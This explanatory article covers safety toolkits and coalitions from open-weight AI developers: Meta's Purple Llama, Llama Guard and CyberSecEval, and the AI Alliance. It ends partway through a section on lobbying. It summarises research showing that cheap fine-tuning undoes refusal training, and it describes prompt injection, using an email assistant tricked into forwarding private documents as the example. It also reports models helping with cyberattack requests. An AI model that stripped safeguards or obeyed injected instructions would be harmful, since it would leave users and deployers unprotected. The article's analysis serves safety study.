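# Safety toolkits and coalitions from open-weight AI developers, and how safety researchers judged them

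## What critics of open weights objected to in 2023

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released some. AI safety researchers and campaigners have objected to such releases, mainly because a developer gives up control of a model by publishing its files. Since December 2023, companies that release open-weight models have responded with free safeguards, test suites and industry coalitions, starting with Meta's Purple Llama project and its Llama Guard classifier. How well these measures address the objection depends largely on who can switch the safeguards off.

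### Weights, fine-tuning and two kinds of safeguard

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the code that lays out the model's structure) can run a private copy, and as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, they don't have to use the developer's program to run it. If the developer built safety checks into that program, a user can avoid them by writing another program. Companies that keep their weights private do not face this problem, because their users send requests to the company's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), and get back only the answers.

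Developers often use the term "open source" loosely to describe open-weight releases. Most of these releases don't include the training data or training code, and some come with conditions. The licence for Llama 2, a language model Meta released in July 2023, excluded commercial use by firms with more than 700 million monthly users.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which changes its weights. Businesses use it to adapt a general model to a specific task. Before release, developers also use it to turn a "base" model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Refusal training is the part of that work that makes a model decline harmful requests. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described how Meta did it. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe answers for the model to imitate.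 They then compared several of the model's answers and picked the safest. Meta trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the chat model further to give answers that the second model scored highly. An early version wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, but the later version refused and explained why.

A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so that the software around the main model can block the unsafe ones. It is an add-on safeguard, which protects only as long as the person running the model keeps it on. Refusal training is a weight-level safeguard, because it changes the model itself and so is part of every download. Another weight-level safeguard is a model's lack of dangerous knowledge, where the developer has removed such material from the training data.

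The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) drew much the same distinction between training safeguards and deployment safeguards, and described how developers layer the two so that one may catch what the other misses. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls all the layers, while a developer of open-weight models can ship the safeguards trained into the weights and recommend the others.

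### Who can switch a safeguard off

A company that builds a tutoring app for schoolchildren on a downloaded model, for example, runs the servers, so pupils cannot remove the safeguards it installs. The company wants protection because it has customers to lose and possibly lawsuits to fear. A free guard classifier is a real gain for such a company, which might otherwise have to build its own.

A careless deployer who intends no harm may build the same app, trust the model's refusal training, fine-tune on lesson material and never test the result. The deployer has installed no add-on safeguard, and the fine-tuning may have weakened the refusal training without anyone noticing.

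Then there is the hostile user with a private copy, who is the operator and the user at once.

| Who runs the model | Add-on safeguard, such as a guard classifier | Weight-level safeguard, such as refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| A company building a product | The company decides, and usually has reason to keep it on; its customers cannot switch it off | Stays in place, though the company's own fine-tuning may weaken it |
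| A careless deployer | Often absent, because nobody installed it | Arrives with the download; ordinary fine-tuning may erode it unnoticed |
| A hostile user with a private copy | The user leaves it out, at no cost | The user can undo it by fine-tuning, with some skill, data and computing power |

The two entries in the bottom row differ in difficulty. Seger and colleagues gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter was in the surrounding code, where a user could remove it with a trivial edit. In their view, making a model more dangerous by fine-tuning was harder, because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and roughly the knowledge of a graduate course in machine learning. Misuse therefore took some effort when the safeguards were in the weights, and the 2023 dispute was largely about how little effort was needed.

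### The critics' case after Llama 2

The argument began when Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. Meta had released it in February 2023 to approved researchers only, but within days the full model was circulating on a file-sharing network. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They complained that LLaMA would write a letter posing as someone's son in need of money, a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT declined. They asked what risk assessment Meta had made, how it was tracking misuse, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

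Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to everyone. This time the chat versions had refusal training, and outside testers had tried to make them fail. Meta (2023) also published a responsible use guide and an acceptable use policy, and Touvron and colleagues pointed to sample code for simple checks on inputs and outputs. This was a serious safety effort compared with February, but nearly all of it relied on the cooperation of whoever downloaded the model.

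Critics objected first that a release is final, with no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues wrote, if serious harm follows. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it or fix a flaw for every user on the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people exploiting the flaw have good reason not to. Hosting sites can take a model down, which may stop casual misusers, but copies on private machines remain.

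The developer also cannot see what people do with private copies of the model, whereas the owner of an API can inspect requests, close accounts and check the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited unlawful uses, but Seger and colleagues considered such licences difficult to enforce, and breaches difficult to track, once a model is free to download. Someone planning a serious crime is also unlikely to be deterred by a licence.

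The objection most relevant to the toolkits is that safeguards can be removed. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, a call to demonstrate outside Meta's San Francisco office, the campaigner Holly Elmore wrote: "Meta's models are not safe if anyone can remove the safety measures." beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* records that the demonstration went ahead. One reader of Elmore's call replied that the framing was misleading because Meta had also released the base models, which had no refusal training to remove. Elmore had not known this and accepted the correction. The correction shows that the objection was worded inexactly, but it also makes the underlying worry somewhat worse, since a hostile user could simply start with the base model. Touvron and colleagues had themselves warned that users of the base models needed to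 take extra steps before deploying them.

Seger and colleagues doubted that the security benefits of publishing software code would carry over to large models. They accepted the argument from supporters of openness that publishing code helps many people find and fix faults in software, and on the whole benefits defenders more than attackers. But faults in a large model take a long time to study, can seldom be fixed by correcting one line, and may persist in products built on the old version because improvements do not reliably reach them. Publishing one model's weights can also help attackers find weaknesses in closed models.

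These critics were worried mainly about future models, and someone could accept their arguments and still think Meta was right to release Llama 2. Seger and colleagues wrote that open release had so far brought substantial net benefits and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. They worried that the next generations might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Elmore's call, too, was mainly about the "even more advanced models" to come. Seger and colleagues wanted a risk assessment before each release that took later fine-tuning into account. For the most capable models, they wanted restricted access or a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step.

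### What fine-tuning did to refusal training

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published experimental support for the claim that safeguards can be removed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through an API. A small amount of hostile fine-tuning largely undid the refusal training of both models, at a cost of less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

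More surprisingly, fine-tuning also weakened safeguards when the user meant no harm. Qi and colleagues trained each model once on ordinary public datasets of the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. With one popular dataset, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama 2 model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was much less damage than hostile fine-tuning did, but enough to matter to a careless deployer. Mixing examples of refusal into the same data lowered the GPT-3.5 figure to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. The grades measured whether an answer broke the rules, and Qi and colleagues acknowledged that the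 grades showed little about how much harm the answer could do in practice.

A second paper that month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), reached the same result on the largest Llama 2 chat model with an inexpensive form of fine-tuning. It concluded that refusal training does not effectively prevent misuse once the weights are public, and noted that Meta's detailed account of its safety work had not discussed this threat. The finding mattered because the fine-tuning cost so much less than the original training. Meta had spent 3.3 million hours of processor time training the Llama 2 family and presented open release as a way to spare others that expense, but it also spared hostile users.

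The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo complicate the critics' case, because they show a closed model is also vulnerable if its owner sells fine-tuning. OpenAI's checks on customers' data did not stop the researchers. But OpenAI could improve those checks, test the fine-tuned models or withdraw the service, whereas Meta could take no comparable step with copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

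Later evidence has not overturned the basic finding. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still judged safeguards "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, despite several attempts to make them survive fine-tuning. They also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which brings the dangerous capabilities that critics feared in 2023 closer. The problem of careless deployers also persists. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), published in November, examines safety loss across publicly shared fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models and proposes a patch to apply after fine-tuning.

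### The case for openness, and why developers had reason to answer

Meta argued that openness made models safer, because thousands of outside developers and researchers could stress-test them and find problems quickly. That autumn Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* with more than 1,800 signatures, including those of Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta. The statement conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

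Open weights do benefit research. They make it easier to study how refusal training fails, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt models to minority languages, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and build on systems they could not afford to train. But critics objected that although outside scrutiny helps to find flaws, finding a flaw does not fix the copies already in circulation.

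Another argument for open weights concerns competition. If only a few companies hold capable models, those companies decide who may use them and for what. Even Blumenthal and Hawley granted that centralisation could stifle innovation and entrench the incumbents. *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg was still arguing in August 2026 that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. This argument is a reason to accept some misuse in order to spread power more widely, even though safeguards can be removed. How much misuse is acceptable depends on marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the harm already possible with existing models and tools.

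By the end of 2023, the developers had political reasons to build safeguards as well as argue their case. Some experts saw the senators' letter as a threat to open-source AI because it arrived while Congress was weighing regulation, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*. Three weeks before the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. OpenAI had once released its models openly but had since changed course, a contrast that Confino (2023) drew in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* on the day Llama 2 came out. In a single week that autumn, President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the British government held its AI Safety Summit, as Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) recounts. Regulation was clearly coming, and developers with working safeguards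 had a better chance of influencing it.

There was also a practical reason for offering safety tools. Touvron and colleagues had told anyone building on Llama 2 to carry out safety testing and tuning suited to their own product. Large firms might manage that alone, but smaller ones had a guide and some sample code to work from. A ready-made classifier and a set of tests would give them something they clearly lacked, regardless of what hostile users did with private copies.

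## Purple Llama and the first Llama Guard, December 2023

On 7 December 2023 Meta announced Purple Llama, a project to give developers free safety tools and tests for building on open-weight models. It began with Llama Guard and CyberSecEval. Llama Guard is a classifier that checks what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. CyberSecEval is a set of tests that measures how often a language model writes insecure code and how often it helps with cyberattacks.

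### What Meta announced

Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) said the project was meant to "level the playing field" for developers who want to deploy generative AI responsibly. Meta's Responsible Use Guide already recommended that developers check all model inputs and outputs against rules suited to their product, and Llama Guard gave them a tool for doing so. Meta also tied the cybersecurity tests to the responsible AI commitments companies had made to the White House. A second version of the announcement, Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, added that the project should build trust in the developers behind the new products. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and "purple" teaming combines the two.

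Meta listed 20 partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance, a days-old coalition that Meta was helping to lead. For most of them, Meta said only that it hoped to improve and distribute the tools together. It had more definite arrangements for the tests. It was working with Papers With Code, a site that tracked benchmark results, and HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, to add the tests to both.

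Meta promised permissive licences that would allow research and commercial use. It released CyberSecEval under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the code with almost no conditions. In the announcement, Meta did not name the licence for Llama Guard's weights or require people using Llama models to run Llama Guard. It still only recommended checking inputs and outputs, as it had in July.

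Joseph Spisak, a director of product management at Meta, told Axios that there was "no real ground truth" for evaluating these models and that a community needed to form to standardise the work (*Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models*, 2023).

### How Llama Guard works

Companies could already use online content moderation tools such as OpenAI's moderation API or Google's Perspective API. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) gave four reasons why these tools suited chatbots poorly. The tools did not distinguish between a user's request and a model's answer, although users mostly seek information and the model supplies it. Each tool enforced one fixed policy. Developers could use the tools only through an API, so they could not fine-tune them. The tools also ran on small models, which understand less than large ones.

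Meta's team started instead from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of the three sizes, mainly because it would be cheap to run. They then fine-tuned it to read a conversation and a list of rules and decide whether the conversation broke them.

The list had six categories: violence and hate; sexual content; guns and illegal weapons; regulated or controlled substances; suicide and self-harm; and criminal planning. A short text under each one explained what was allowed and what was not. For example, if a person expressed an intent to harm themselves, any answer that did not point to health resources counted as unsafe, however supportive it was. Criminal planning covered offences, such as theft or arson, that did not fit the other categories. Inan and colleagues called this a sample list and did not claim that it covered every risk.

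Meta's researchers built the dataset from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had published in 2022, in which people tried to draw harmful answers out of a model. They kept only the first human message of each conversation and had one of Meta's Llama models write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled every message and answer as safe or unsafe, and named the category where one applied. The researchers used a random three quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs for training and the rest for testing.

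The dataset was small and lopsided, with 3,915 prompts in the criminal planning category and 89 in suicide and self-harm. Biological and chemical weapons, among the critics' main worries about future models, came under guns and illegal weapons, which had just 166 prompts. Cyberattacks had no category of their own.

When a developer runs Llama Guard, the software assembles a prompt with four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the policy (numbered categories with descriptions), the conversation to be judged, and the required answer format. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories violated. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should pass the question and flag the answer as criminal planning. The same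 model can assess both users' and chatbots' messages because only the wording of the instruction changes.

A developer can make the filter stricter or looser by using the probability behind its verdict. The filter is a language model, so it writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability that the first token will be "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the threshold above which to block a message. The developer of a tutoring app for children might block at 0.2 and accept more false alarms, while the developer of a tool for crime novelists might block at 0.8.

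Developers can also change the categories without retraining the model, since the policy is text in the prompt. They can write new category names and descriptions (zero-shot prompting), or include two to four examples for each category too (few-shot prompting). A developer who wants to check for only one category can list just that one.

This works only if the model applies the policy it is given rather than memorising Meta's six categories. During training, the researchers therefore randomly removed categories that an example did not violate. In other cases, they removed every category that the example violated and changed its label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. A model trained this way has to learn that the same message can be unsafe under one policy and acceptable under another.

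Llama Guard therefore enforces whatever policy its operator writes. This is sensible for businesses, since a pharmacy's chatbot needs different rules about drugs from a school's. But an operator can also switch off any category by deleting a line of text, without having to remove the whole classifier.

### The results and how to read them

Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message raises recall but usually lowers precision, because more harmless messages are flagged too. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, while one that guesses at random scores roughly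 the proportion of harmful messages in the test, which was about 0.48 for Meta's own prompts.

Meta's researchers tested Llama Guard on three datasets. The first was the quarter of their own examples that they had held back from training. The second, published by OpenAI, contained 1,680 prompts labelled according to OpenAI's moderation policy. The third was ToxicChat, about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and chatbots. For the two outside datasets, the researchers gave Llama Guard the relevant policy in its prompt but no examples.

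| Test (AUPRC, higher is better) | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, users' prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, chatbot's answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test set is the least informative result. The same red team labelled the training and test examples under the same policy, while the other two tools were built around different rules. OpenAI's tool, for instance, had no weapons category, so its score of 0.035 on weapons prompts, against Llama Guard's 0.798, is little evidence of how well it did the job OpenAI designed it for.

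The outside sets are a fairer comparison. On OpenAI's data, Llama Guard scored within 0.01 of OpenAI's tool, and it scored higher, at 0.872, when given a few examples in the prompt. It also did best on ToxicChat, which none of the three had trained on, though its score of 0.626 leaves plenty of room for error. Scores are not comparable across datasets because AUPRC tends to fall as harmful messages become rarer. Developers could improve Llama Guard's performance by fine-tuning it. When fine-tuned on only a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

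These were good results for a free model that a company could run on its own machines. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, the programmer Willison (2023) described Llama Guard as effectively an openly released alternative to OpenAI's moderation service. A company using it would not have to send its customers' conversations to a competitor or depend on that competitor's prices and policies.

The Llama Guard paper acknowledged several weaknesses. All the fine-tuning data was in English, so the researchers did not guarantee the classifier's performance in other languages. It might also judge poorly on topics outside its training data. Because it is a language model, someone might be able to manipulate it through the text it reads. Later versions of Llama Guard addressed some of these gaps.

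### What a classifier catches, and for whom

A classifier can perform worse in use than its test score suggests, because harmful requests make up about half of Meta's test prompts but normally a tiny share of real traffic. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 90 harmful prompts and 1,998 harmless ones.

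| | Number of prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Of the 2,088 flags, 90 are correct, a precision of about 4%. The other 1,998 are on harmless prompts. If half of the 100,000 prompts were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of almost 98%, because 45,000 of its 46,000 flags would be correct.

The rate of false alarms may be higher than 2%. With the threshold at 0.5, Llama Guard caught 86% of the harmful prompts in Meta's test set, and 88% of its flags were right. Given the mix of prompts in the data, those two figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones. At that rate, the imaginary chatbot would reject about 11,000 harmless prompts. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because even the safe prompts in Meta's data came from people trying to provoke a model,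 and so look more suspicious than ordinary requests. But a company would have to measure the rate on its own users. GPT-4, which the researchers also tested as a classifier, caught 95% of the harmful prompts, but only 72% of its flags were right.

Such a filter can still be useful. In the illustrative example, a flagged prompt is about 43 times as likely to be harmful as a prompt picked at random. A company that doesn't want to block all 2,088 flagged prompts could send them to a slower second check or have staff review a sample. The main model's refusal training may also stop some of the ten harmful prompts that the classifier misses.

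All of this assumes that the prompts pass through the classifier. If the same 100 harmful prompts came from people running private copies of Llama 2 without Llama Guard, all 100 would reach the model. If 60 went through a company's chatbot with Llama Guard and 40 went to private copies, the classifier would catch 54 of those 60. Even a perfect classifier would miss the other 40. Refusing those would depend on the model's refusal training, which fine-tuning can undo.

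The first Llama Guard therefore did not answer the critics' objection about hostile users. Meta had not claimed that it did. It addressed the announcement to developers who wanted to act responsibly, who were the people the tool could help.

### The first CyberSecEval

The other part of the launch was a way to find faults in a model before releasing it or building on it. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family for two problems.

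The first problem affects programmers who mean no harm. Many let a language model write part of their code, and programmers at Meta accepted 22% of an internal assistant's suggestions. If those suggestions contain security holes, so will the finished software. To measure this, the researchers built a detector with 189 rules that recognise 50 kinds of insecure coding practice in eight programming languages. The 50 kinds come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws.

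Meta's researchers first ran the detector over a large body of open-source code to find risky code written by human programmers. They turned each instance into a test in one of two forms. In the autocomplete form, the model was given the ten lines before the risky one and had to continue. In the instruction form, another language model turned the surrounding code into a plain request, such as one for a program that reads a certain kind of file. The detector then checked whether the model under test had repeated the bad practice.

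On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests. Models that were better at coding tended to do worse, and Bhatt and colleagues speculated that these models had learned more of everything in their training data, including insecure coding practices. One exception was the model they called the most capable coder, a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which failed 25% of the tests.

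Every test came from a spot where a human had already written insecure code, so the 30% figure does not apply to AI-written code in general. For the tests themselves, the figure is probably a little low. When the researchers checked 50 outputs per language by hand, 96% of the detector's warnings were right, but the detector had missed about a fifth of the insecure code.

The second problem was whether models would help an attacker. The same code can often be harmless or harmful, depending on its purpose. A script that encrypts a folder can protect its owner's files or hold someone else's to ransom, so the researchers tested how models responded when the request pointed to an attack. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments, the team combined them into full requests, and a Llama model reworded these for variety. This gave 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in ATT&CK, a widely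 used catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE.

Each model answered every prompt three times. A simple program first picked out the refusals. For each remaining answer, one Llama model described how the answer would affect an attack, and a Code Llama model judged whether it would help the attacker. The researchers compared these automatic verdicts with their own reading of 465 answers. The automatic method was right about 94% of the answers it judged helpful to an attacker, and it found 84% of all the helpful answers.

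On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests. They complied more often when a request could have had an innocent purpose, such as finding the machines on a network, and less often when it plainly had none, such as hiding on a hacked system. The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models, and the researchers suggested this was because the Code Llama models were better able to help and had possibly had less safety training. Meta deserves credit for publishing a test on which its own models did poorly.

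The 53% figure calls for some caution. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a May 2026 review of such tests, notes that the release gave no figure for agreement among human labellers, which matters because "helpful to an attacker" is partly a judgement call. Bhatt and colleagues noted that they tested only single requests and did not check whether the answers could be combined into a working attack. The test therefore measured a model's willingness to help more than the damage it could help to do.

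Meta expected the tests to make language models less useful to attackers. That is plausible for a model that a company hosts, since the company can find the categories in which the model helps attackers, train it to refuse and test it again. For an open-weight model, the gain lasts only until someone fine-tunes the refusals away, and CyberSecEval did not test for that. Improvements prompted by the suite's insecure-code tests are likely to last, because a programmer who wants secure code has no reason to undo them.

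### Reactions in December 2023

Few AI safety researchers seem to have commented publicly on Purple Llama itself. The critics in Axios' launch-day report found Meta's approach inadequate for controlling misuse of an open model, but they were discussing the earlier Responsible Use Guide. Hancox-Li's newsletter, *This Week in Responsible AI*, linked to the announcement without comment.

The most favourable response came from Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its weights private. In the 18 December issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 353*, Clark (2023) took Llama Guard as a sign that increasingly powerful models could be used to police other models, so AI was part of the solution as well as part of the problem. He did not discuss what happens when a user leaves the classifier out.

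Neither this silence nor the critics' general case against open weights shows what they thought of the toolkit. They may have found little to dispute in a free filter for businesses. They objected to the release of the weights, and Purple Llama didn't change how Meta released models or claim to make the safeguards harder to remove.

The sharpest criticism came from Willison and concerned the companies that Purple Llama was meant to help. He focused on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will later read. An assistant that summarises a user's email, for example, might follow an instruction in one of the messages to forward private documents to a stranger. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

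Willison was disappointed that Meta's material mentioned prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, and wrongly described it there as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions". That is a different problem, usually called jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. He thought protection against prompt injection was far more important than either of CyberSecEval's two subjects. He guessed that Meta had said so little because its researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

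His count was slightly harsh if it covers the Llama Guard paper, since the version dated 13 December warns that prompt injection might alter or bypass the classifier. But the warning did not provide a defence, and he was right on the main point. Llama Guard checked for harmful subject matter, and an instruction to forward a document contains none. How much this gap mattered depended on the product. A chatbot that answers questions from a public help page has few secrets to leak and cannot take actions, so an offensive answer may well be the greater danger for its owner. For an assistant that can read private files and send messages, the first Purple Llama release offered almost no protection against prompt injection, the most obvious attack.

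Meta filled part of the gap in April 2024 with *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, which added tests for prompt injection. Between 25% and 50% of the attempts succeeded against each model tested, including Meta's new Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.

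## The AI Alliance's safety work and its lobbying, 2023 to 2026

On 5 December 2023, two days before Meta announced Purple Llama, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition to promote open development of AI. The Alliance set out to collect and improve safety tools from many organisations, whereas Purple Llama was mostly Meta's own toolkit. The Alliance also lobbied against bills that would have put new duties on the developers of the most powerful models, including one that AI safety advocates sponsored.

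### Members and first aims

In its launch announcement, the AI Alliance named more than 50 founding members and collaborators. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and more than a dozen universities. The leading closed developers did not join. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among those missing.

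Even so, Meta listed several of these companies as Purple Llama partners two days later. In TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI*, Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, said he didn't see what Google, Microsoft or AWS would gain from joining yet another group, and one "heavily run by Meta".

The Alliance had six aims. One was to develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of "vetted safety, security and trust tools". Others covered open models, software for AI chips, education, and events to encourage open development. The Alliance also planned from the start to inform policymakers about the benefits and risks of AI and about "precision regulation". None of the six aims mentioned making safeguards harder to remove from a downloaded model.

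The AI Alliance started with safety work. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, told TechTarget that the alliance's safety and trust group had already started to meet and that a public policy and advocacy group would follow.

The founders had not settled what they meant by "open". Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, told Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, that a working group would form a view, perhaps with a framework for releasing models at different levels of openness. Lazzaro pointed out that Meta had its own reasons to want a new definition, because researchers had that year called its description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Still, such a framework was promising for safety, because critics such as Seger and colleagues had asked for staged release,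 and an industry standard for degrees of openness could have given developers a way to do it. The Alliance did not list one among its first-year achievements.

### The guide and the survey

Joseph Spisak of Meta, who had also spoken for Purple Llama, and Dean Wampler of IBM led the safety group. The AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* page lists a half-hour meeting every other Thursday. By December 2024 the group had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations, according to the Alliance's review of its first year. They included people from Intel, Sony, Stanford University and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models.

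One of the AI Alliance's first products was a "living guide" to trust and safety for developers and business leaders fairly new to the subject. Members would keep updating it. The guide defines common terms, recommends ways to build safety into an application, and introduces the main projects in the field, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also became the promised catalogue of tools, many of them from members, including Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian (another guard classifier) and AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

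A guide like this is most useful to careless deployers, who may never have heard of a guard classifier, and of no use to someone who wants to misuse a model. The Alliance's review gave figures for members, projects and event attendees, but not for how many developers had read the guide or installed a tool because of it. It also did not describe any test that a tool had to pass to enter the catalogue, although the founders had promised "vetted" tools.

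The working group also asked members what they did about safety and what they lacked. Spisak, Greco and colleagues published the answers in *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety* at the end of 2024. They described it as a survey of 100 members and reported 110 responses. About half of respondents worked for enterprises, although enterprises made up only 19% of the Alliance's members, so the results lean towards large companies.

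Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10. Their main reasons, in order, were legal concerns, regulation and customer satisfaction. This supports the view that a company with a product to protect will usually keep its safeguards on, and suggests that the law is much of the reason.

Respondents did not trust the existing safety benchmarks, several of which Alliance members had built. Their top request was better evaluations, ahead of automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its faults) and better guardrails. Spisak and colleagues added "No surprises here!!" and remarked that safety had been less of a focus as companies and start-ups kept releasing open models.

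Two thirds of respondents had not seen a use of AI that was too risky to deploy, which Spisak and colleagues thought ran "counter to many narratives". But critics most feared people who download a model to do harm, and a survey of companies and universities about their own applications cannot measure that danger. Such users came up only indirectly, in a reading list at the end that included a paper on tamper-resistant safeguards. The Alliance introduced the paper as a sign that developers could "in principle" reinforce the safety of open-weight models.

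### The evaluation initiative

In December 2024 the Alliance announced a three-part Trust and Safety Evaluation Initiative to address the problem its members had complained about.

- A taxonomy, or organised list, of everything a developer might want to test, from hate speech to performance, with separate criteria for fields such as finance and healthcare.
- Tests for each entry in the taxonomy, and leaderboards to help developers choose among them.
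- A "reference stack", meaning a recommended set of programs for running the tests, both during development and while a product is in use.

The first leaderboard, Safety BAT, compared benchmarks with one another. If two benchmarks rank the same models in much the same order, a developer learns little from running the second. Safety BAT helps developers pick a small set of benchmarks with broad coverage and little overlap, which saves time and computing costs. It addresses only part of the complaint about trust, because two benchmarks can produce similar rankings and still both predict poorly how a model behaves in a real product.

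The Alliance addressed the whole project to "AI builders". Its March 2025 slides, *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative*, list the questions it expected from them. The first is where a non-expert should start, and another is how to run the tests "on my private tuned models and apps". The tuned-models question is valuable because a company that reran a safety test after fine-tuning would at least find out whether it had weakened the model's refusal training.

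The tests do not restrain a person who deliberately removes a model's safeguards. A developer could run the tests on a model stripped of its safeguards to learn what a hostile user would get, but the plans the Alliance presented in March 2025 did not include this.

There is little evidence that developers took up the initiative. The Alliance announced version 0.1 of the reference stack in December 2024. A year later, the project's main repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, *trust-safety-evals*, still described its contents as "skeleton" documentation, with code to follow soon. In December 2025 a listing of the repository showed 12 stars (users' bookmarks) and two forks (copies others had made to work on). The most recent change was on 1 December.

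These counts probably understate the work somewhat. By January 2026 the AI Alliance was running the reference stack as a separate project with its own website, so people may have used code that was not in the first repository. The stack also relied on popular existing programs. Spisak and colleagues noted that one of them, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, has been a standard tool in hundreds of papers. But the credit for that popularity belongs to the people who built it, and it does not show that the Alliance's additions changed what developers did.

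### Lobbying on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

In 2024 the Alliance also responded to consultations by two US agencies, one on models with widely available weights and the other on managing the misuse of powerful models. Its opposition to two state bills was more contentious.

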